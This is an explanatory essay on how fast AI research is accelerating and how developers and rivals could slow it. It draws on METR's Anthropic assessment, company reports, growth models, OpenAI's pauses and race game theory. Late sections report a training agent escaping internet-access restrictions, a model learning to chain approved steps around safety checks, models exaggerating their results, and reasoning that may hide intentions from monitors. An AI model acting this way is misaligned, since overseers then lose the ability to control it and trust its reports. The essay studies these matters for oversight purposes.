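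Companies and governments have more choice over the chip supply in a longer takeoff. If it lasts a decade, they can decide how many factories and power stations to build, but if it lasts six months, they have to work with roughly the chips already made or on order.

Even then, a company can quickly change how it uses its own chips. If a third of them are doing research and the rest are serving customers, moving them all to research would triple both the AI labour and the compute for experiments. Research effort would then triple whatever the elasticity, because neither input would become scarcer relative to the other. With λ at 0.6, software progress would be about 1.9 times as fast. But the company would lose the revenue that helps pay for its next order of chips.

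## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The growth equations describe AI systems that do all the research. Today people still lead the work, with a lot of help from AI, so researchers can measure how much faster progress is with that help than before. Outsiders had little data on this until late 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let METR examine its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

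The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

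Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as its assumption about the spread of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

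The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, raises the possibility that Anthropic instead tunes its models more closely to its own internal tests, which would inflate its scores.

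Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's newest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He explains that the internal models make it hard to maintain that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, as someone could argue from the released models alone. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look bigger than it was.

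METR also considered evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed with one another about the cause. Brinsa recounts that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to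 implement, and that with AI they now tried far more.

As in the second researcher's example, people typically chose the ideas and AI made them easier to try. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although some researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the information because other developers could use it to move faster.

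The public can therefore partly check the 1.9 figure, but it has to trust METR on much of the rest. This matters most for the claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't see the analysis behind that finding either, though it would be some of the best evidence available on whether experiments limit the pace of research.

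The hidden evidence may not be decisive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A range from 1.3 to 3 is also about as wide as the one METR got from the benchmark scores alone.

METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

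In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research by a significant amount, though by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Outside access to the private version revealed a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic's own publications had not made clear. The company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but found it plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

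The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

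### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have much more than doubled the amount of work Anthropic's researchers get done. Cotra (2026) estimates the increase at about tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

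The first step separates software from chips. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add together. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for total progress to become twice as fast. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that the capabilities index rises steadily with the combined growth of compute and efficiency.

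Next, she adds compute for experiments, which she assumes is as important as research labour. She combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function, so research effort is the square root of their product. She also assumes that AI has not changed the supply of that compute. Tripling software progress then takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. In the past, hiring and growing compute made up for the increasing difficulty. But the human workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary increase in labour may have reached about tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

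It is also very sensitive to the first number. The table applies the first two steps to several of METR's figures, assuming that software supplied half of the earlier progress:

| Total progress compared with before | Software progress | Research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

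All four rows are compatible with METR's assessment, so the evidence allows anything from a moderate increase in labour to an enormous one.

Cotra uses "a tenfold increase" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day that passed outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6, matching a tenfold increase in speed would take about 46 times as many researchers. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it with any number of people.

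In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But they voted by clicking emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People can also do their own tasks 12 times as fast without the company's research speeding up that much, so the match may be a coincidence.

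Her argument bears on the debate about compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights on each, extra labour could at most double research effort, so it could not by itself have tripled software progress. METR's central estimate is therefore some evidence against such a low ceiling, provided AI labour caused the speedup.

### What the companies report about themselves

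In June 2026, several months before METR's assessment, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In one simple model, output is a Cobb-Douglas function that gives equal weight to code and all other research work. Eight times as much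 code, with no increase in other work, then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. If half of all the code is padding, output only doubles.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Ryan Greenblatt was more skeptical in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took the claim to mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as giving its employees four hours of working time for every hour they had, and he thought a gain of that size very unlikely. By November, Cotra was inferring a gain of more than fourfold.

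Anthropic's evidence is strongest for tasks with a fixed goal. The company tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these gains depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the results don't mean that real training has become 52 times as fast.

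To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the record up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It chose the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

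OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports similar figures. Before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth of users more than $7,000.

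These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, which may differ a great deal from how much it helps them. OpenAI also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its compute had grown considerably over the same period, which would probably have led to more experiments even without help from AI.

OpenAI's staff still directed much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. By November, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were completing 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An assistant that fails half the time can still save a lot of work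 if people can quickly spot the failures, but it can't run a research programme by itself.

### Tests on whole research problems

In one experiment that Anthropic describes, AI agents did almost all the work of studying whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

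Epoch AI got a much worse result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully succeed. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

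In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two research questions whose answers nobody had published yet. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

The agents seem to have failed because they lacked good ideas about what to try and couldn't reliably tell whether their ideas had worked. Poor programming is unlikely to explain the failures, since the agents could build and run what they needed. The difficulty of grading open-ended work doesn't fully explain them either, because Epoch could measure the gain from each method. However, two questions and one training method are a small sample, and the models have since improved.

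These failures are compatible with METR's judgement that models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. At Anthropic, experienced researchers supply the ideas and reject bad results, which the agents in these tests did badly. Anthropic argues that such judgement is a small part of the work, because designs as important as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI can speed up research a lot before it has good ideas of its own, although people's judgement will then limit the speedup.

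### Trials that compare people with and without AI

Surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up research, as METR found in an early trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI.

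METR repeated the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger because the trial missed many of the cases in which AI would have saved the most time. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks they most wanted its help with.

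In November METR tried a design that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This was a small pilot on the kind of task AI does best. It also measured only the gain from one model to the next, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

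AI can also speed up work more than it raises the work's value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors in Anthropic's software, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the job, so the fixes did not save it four years of engineering time.

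In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on staff surveys. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI

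METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation for the speedup, but a company also uses compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that compute for experiments accounts for much of the speedup. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli lowers AI's share of the speedup from 80% to less than half.

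He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles labour and the company also doubles research compute, software progress becomes twice as fast. With the extra labour alone, it would become only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. This also weakens the second step of Cotra's argument, because doubling the speed of software progress in this model takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too.

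How much of the speedup to credit to AI depends on what one wants to know. If Anthropic assigned more chips to research only because AI had made its researchers more productive, none of the speedup would have happened without AI, so AI deserves credit for all of it. If a regulator wants to know what a cap on research compute would achieve, Tadepalli's calculation is the relevant one. It suggests a cap could remove more than half of the speedup while leaving the AI systems in use.

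Ramez Naam doubts that the acceleration is as large as companies' figures suggest. He was among the outsiders who placed Mythos Preview roughly on the existing trend. METR's assessment partly answers this point, because it includes later unreleased models and so does not depend on one score. It is a weaker answer to his wider objection that AI does far worse at real work inside companies than its test results suggest. METR calls the link between its figures and broader abilities uncertain.

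Some of the companies' evidence supports Nathan Lambert's objection that separate improvements get lost in the work of combining them. Anthropic reports that people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, and that its employees have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Employees feel twelve times as fast while models improve twice as fast, and that gap is also roughly what Lambert would expect.

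Cotra attributes the same difference to the need for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. She and Lambert agree that most of the gain in individual speed never reaches the finished model, but they disagree about whether the part that does will keep growing as AI improves. Lambert expects friction to grow too, keeping progress roughly linear. Cotra points out that even maintaining a doubled rate of progress requires AI's help to keep increasing. If Anthropic has maintained that rate for a year, friction has not yet cancelled out the improvements in AI.

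### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR's assessment is good evidence of a feedback loop in which better models are helping people build the next models sooner. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large, without more staff or chips. Anthropic's record can't show whether this is happening, because the company was hiring and adding compute throughout the period.

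We can also learn little from a single yearly average about whether progress is still speeding up. The average would be 2 if progress doubled in speed in October 2025 and stayed there for a year, but also if it rose steadily from 1 to 3 times the old rate over that year. In the first case, AI might have given research a one-time boost that would eventually fade as ideas got harder to find. In the second, faster research might be producing better AI, which speeds up research further. METR would need several measurements a few months apart to distinguish the two cases, and the benchmarks behind its index are running out of hard questions.

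Part of the speedup probably comes from changes that companies can make only once. In about ten weeks, agents at OpenAI went from doing less than one day of work per human workday to doing more than three, partly because the company gave them a much larger share of its compute. It can't keep increasing that share, so further gains have to come from more chips or from agents that are better or need less compute. The size of those gains depends on the returns to research.

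METR measured the actual speed of research at Anthropic, which depends on how the company chose to run it. Anthropic decided how many people to hire, how many chips to set aside for experiments and how soon employees could use unreleased models. If it had kept new models from its researchers until outsiders had tested them, the researchers would have had to wait longer to use each model in developing the next. It is unknown how much faster Anthropic could have gone at full effort, partly because METR never finished checking how much compute went to safety.

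Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors accelerate. If the company was right, its secrecy also slowed the rest of the field.

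## What a single developer can choose to slow

A company can slow its own AI research without the agreement of a rival or a government. It directly controls:

- how much of its compute goes to building more capable models, and how much to serving customers or to safety research
- which research tasks its AI systems may do
- whether people must approve each new model before it helps to build the next
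- how soon its own staff may use a new model

A company could use these controls to apply the restrictions Ord names, such as careful monitoring, monthly speed limits and enforced pauses. He suggests considering them partly because self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to respond. He also worries that a single misaligned system could corrupt all of its successors.

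A developer that wants to help safety research keep up can achieve more by moving compute to it from capabilities research than by slowing everything. Suppose a company spends 90% of its research compute on capabilities and 10% on safety, then changes the split to 80% and 20%. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.6 for both kinds of research, capabilities research slows by only about 7%, while safety research becomes about 1.5 times as fast.

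### Cutting compute in the growth equation

In the growth equation for fully automated research, the speed of progress at any given level of algorithmic efficiency A is proportional to C^λ, where C is research compute. With λ at 0.6, halving C reduces the speed to about 66% of what it would have been (0.5^0.6 ≈ 0.66).

This stretches the curve over about 1.5 times as long without changing its shape. In the earlier example, where β (the exponent for ideas getting harder to find) is 0.5, the first doubling of A would take about 9 months instead of 6, and each later doubling would still take about 7% less time than the one before.

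To stop the acceleration, the company would have to keep cutting. Percentage growth is proportional to C^λ × A^(λ−β), so it stays constant only if C changes in proportion to

A^(−(λ−β)/λ)

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent is −1/6, so the company has to cut research compute by about 11% each time A doubles. After ten doublings, compute is down to 1,024^(−1/6), or about 31%, of its starting level.

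The table compares this with other choices, using the same values of λ and β:

| Choice | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | about 3 months | about 45 months | after about 90 months |
| A single three-month pause | about 3 months | about 48 months | after about 93 months |
| Research compute halved for good | about 5 months | about 68 months | after about 136 months |
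| Compute cut by 11% per doubling | 6 months | 60 months | none |
| Three-month pause between doublings | about 6 months, with the pause | about 72 months | none |

These figures are illustrative. They assume that AI does all the research, that λ and β never change, that each improvement feeds back immediately except during a pause, and that the company gets no ideas from outside. The required cuts depend heavily on the returns ratio r, because the exponent in the formula equals −(1 − 1/r). The example uses an r of 1.2. If r were 2, compute would have to fall to about 3% of its starting level after ten doublings. If r were below 1, growth would slow without any cuts.

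The 31% refers to the amount of compute, and a growing company would have to cut research's share much further. Ten doublings at a steady pace take five years. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year over that time, research's share would have to fall to about 0.3% of its original value. Managers would have to keep more and more chips out of research even as those chips became more valuable for it.

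### Pauses, approvals and reserved tasks

A three-month pause between doublings removes the asymptote because each doubling then takes at least that long, however good the AI becomes. Requiring people to approve each new model also rules out an asymptote if approval takes a fixed time, because it sets a minimum time for each generation, but growth could still be very fast.

Delaying internal use also slows research more as progress speeds up. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months and researchers wait three months for each new model. They then have about 71% of the AI labour they would have had without the wait, and research moves at about 81% of the speed it could have. If efficiency doubles every three months, the same wait halves their AI labour and reduces the speed to 66%.

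Reserving some tasks for people can have the strongest effect. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, as in Tadepalli's example, and people keep a tenth of the work, research labour can grow at most tenfold. With λ at 0.6, progress is then at most about four times as fast at a given level of A. Once research reaches this limit, further software improvements add no effective labour. With β at 0.5, each doubling of A then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, unless the company hires more people. The rule would turn an accelerating loop into a slowing one, but only if people really did the reserved work. If they approved an AI system's plans after a few seconds, they would limit the pace much less.

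A monthly speed limit leaves the company free to choose how to meet it. A cap of about 12% a month, for example, allows one doubling every six months and would require the same shrinking compute budget as in the table. But the company would also have to measure its progress accurately every month, and even METR's long assessment of Anthropic left a wide range of plausible speedups. With measurements that uncertain, a company could exceed its limit for months without knowing, or slow down unnecessarily.

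### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Under its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic treats a particular speed of AI progress as a sign that stronger precautions are necessary. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would, so that one year brings two years of progress.

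The policy's second route requires the pace of progress to double, so doubling the productivity of researchers is not enough. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

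On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. METR had judged it plausible that the company had met the threshold as early as July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by then.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it observes or one it expects. Outsiders still disagree about whether the doubling had already happened.

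Acting on expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late. Benchmark scores can show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its 2 November filing that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

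Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. The policy mainly calls for closer monitoring of the work. Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and public reports reviewed by outsiders. The policy includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

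These precautions may slow research a little by using staff time and compute, though that is not their purpose. The company's business plan favors speeding research up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core plan is to close the loop of recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause followed a security incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the statement, while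 smaller runs went ahead to test the safeguards.

During the pause, some Astra training and evaluation continued because it already met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other Astra jobs had to wait. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so capability research lost more time than safety research. This is close to the shift in compute described above.

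The new safeguards also slow research for as long as they run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the AI activity it monitors. If a company monitored all its research within a fixed compute budget, about 83% of the budget would be left for research. With λ at 0.6, progress would be about 10% slower. That is an upper estimate for this overhead, since OpenAI does not monitor all of its research this way. It suggests that close monitoring could slow research much less than stopping would.

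A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in training got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of those models with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not end the pause until it had carried out further security tests and confirmed that it had fixed the weakness. The pause ended on 1 October.

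Both pauses were short compared with the trends in earlier sections. If a company's software efficiency doubles every six months, a two-week halt in progress leaves it about 5% below where it would have been. If efficiency doubled every month, the same halt would leave it about 28% below. A company therefore loses more of its lead from a pause of the same length when takeoff is faster, which is when it may have the most reason to pause.

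Since then OpenAI has made stopping part of its normal procedures. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safety precautions before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

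OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. The review before staff use matters most for takeoff, because it determines when a model can start helping to build its successor. The company has used this control at least once, when it paused internal use of a new model that had worked around its safety checks.

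Who can stop the work also matters. When monitoring raises a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Larger decisions belong to the company's leaders, who also answer for its revenue. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the leaders can accept or reject its advice, even when the group wants to slow down, and a board committee oversees the result.

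On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Their proposal resembles Ord's pauses at set levels of capability, but they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits.

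### Whether people control every stage

If people control everything that determines the speed of AI progress, the argument from choice is right almost by definition. El Louadi (2025) defends a claim of this kind in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, quoting a review by McKenzie and colleagues which concluded that "the relevant degrees of freedom are controlled by humans at every stage". People choose what a model trains on, what counts as success and how much compute to use. Even when an AI system searches for better designs, people decide which designs it can consider and how they are scored. El Louadi adds that human researchers conceived every major design advance from 2023 to 2025, and that self-improvement experiments levelled off after one or two rounds.

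This was a reasonable description of much AI research in 2025, but METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made El Louadi's argument much weaker, because that argument relies on there being no acceleration. People still supply most of the important ideas, so the assessment does not show that they have lost control.

The claim is also too broad, because nobody chooses how quickly ideas become harder to find. El Louadi himself reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He takes this as a sign of diminishing returns. The evidence is weak, because the best models had few questions left to get right, but if he is correct, companies faced a limit they had not chosen.

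A more serious objection is that people can have the authority to stop a process without understanding it well enough to know when to stop it. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which people might then find hard to understand and control. Companies often disclose risks that never materialise, but Anthropic had already failed to notice one acceleration while it was happening.

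The model that OpenAI withdrew from internal use is a more direct example. OpenAI found that a model working on long tasks can learn what an approval system fails to check. Each step may seem acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Human approval of individual actions would not have been enough, so the company began monitoring whole sequences. Its monitors also examine a model's written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it.

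The simplest controls require the least understanding of what an AI system is doing. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts output if the control system itself fails. A manager can use it, or cut the research budget, without following the model's research. These controls should therefore outlast finer ones, such as deciding which experiments an AI system may run or judging whether its new training method is safe. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act, so the system's speed makes little difference if nobody notices a problem for a month.

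Careful review also gets harder as AI labour grows. If a company's human reviewers can check all of its AI research today and their number stays the same, they will be able to check less than 0.1% of it after ten doublings of AI labour. The company can let AI systems do most of the checking, as Anthropic and OpenAI are starting to do, but its control then depends on how far it can trust those systems. Or it can limit research to the pace of its human reviewers, which would keep people in control but give up most of the speed that AI could provide.

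## Whether rivals and governments can slow the whole field

When one company slows its research, takeoff slows only if its rivals don't carry on. If they do, the company falls behind and someone else builds very capable AI at about the same time. On this argument, the field moves at the pace of the least cautious developer with enough chips and skill to compete. Although each developer can choose to stop its own work, it can't stop the others, so it has to treat the speed of takeoff as close to a fact.

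### A race between two developers

Suppose companies A and B are level, and each has to choose between racing and slowing down to make its system safe. The first to build a very capable AI wins a market worth 10 units of profit, and if they finish together they share it. If the winner rushed, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the market and costs each company 10 units. These are the average results, with A's first:

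| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| A races | 8, −1 | 3.5, 3.5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 5 if B slows, and 3.5 instead of −1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 3.5 each, although they would get 5 each if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A large enough lead changes the result. If slowing down delays a company by six months and A is a year ahead, A can slow down and still finish first whatever B does. Slowing down then gives A the whole market without the risk, which is worth 10, while racing is worth 8. A would therefore slow down without any agreement. But the delay uses up half its lead, and a second delay of the same length would leave the companies level.

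Fear of a shared disaster also changes what each company prefers. If the chance of disaster after a rushed win is 40% instead of 10%, racing alone brings A only 2, so A prefers to slow down as long as it expects B to do the same. If it expects B to race, it still loses less by racing (−1) than by slowing (−4). Each company now wants to match the other, so each mainly needs confidence that the other will slow down too. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gets the same pattern from a similar game with different numbers. In her version, nobody wants to build the system at all when destruction is nearly certain.

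In the example above, the change comes at a 25% chance of disaster because each company counts only its own losses. If a disaster did 1,000 units of harm and a company cared about all of it, slowing down alongside its rival would be better at any chance above about 0.5%. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity. At those odds, two self-interested companies would race, while a government that counted everyone's losses would want both to slow down.

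The ability to check on a rival can help even when the risk is low. In the case with the 10% chance, suppose both companies promise to slow down but B secretly races. B gets 8 if A never finds out. If A does find out and starts racing too, B has only some probability w of finishing first, and its average payoff from cheating is 9w − 1. When w is below two-thirds, that is less than the 5 B would get by keeping its promise. So A doesn't have to detect cheating immediately, only early enough to have a reasonable chance of catching up. A fine of more than 3 units would also remove the temptation, but somebody would need the authority to impose it.

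### Technological determinism

The race argument belongs to an older debate about technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path people can do little to change. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

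The conjecture contains no dates, so it would be equally true if superintelligence arrived in 2030 or in 2130. Although it sounds like a case for inevitability, it gives no reason to think that takeoff speed is beyond people's control. In the same book, Bostrom recommends that people delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would be pointless if they had no influence over timing.

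In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. People may choose freely which technologies to use, but societies whose choices make them poorer or weaker lose ground to others or end up copying them. On a large scale, the competitive choices survive, so technology seems to have driven history. On a small scale, or where competition is weak, people's values and institutions explain much more. Japan's gunmakers, for example, barely improved their weapons during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country built a modern army within a few decades.

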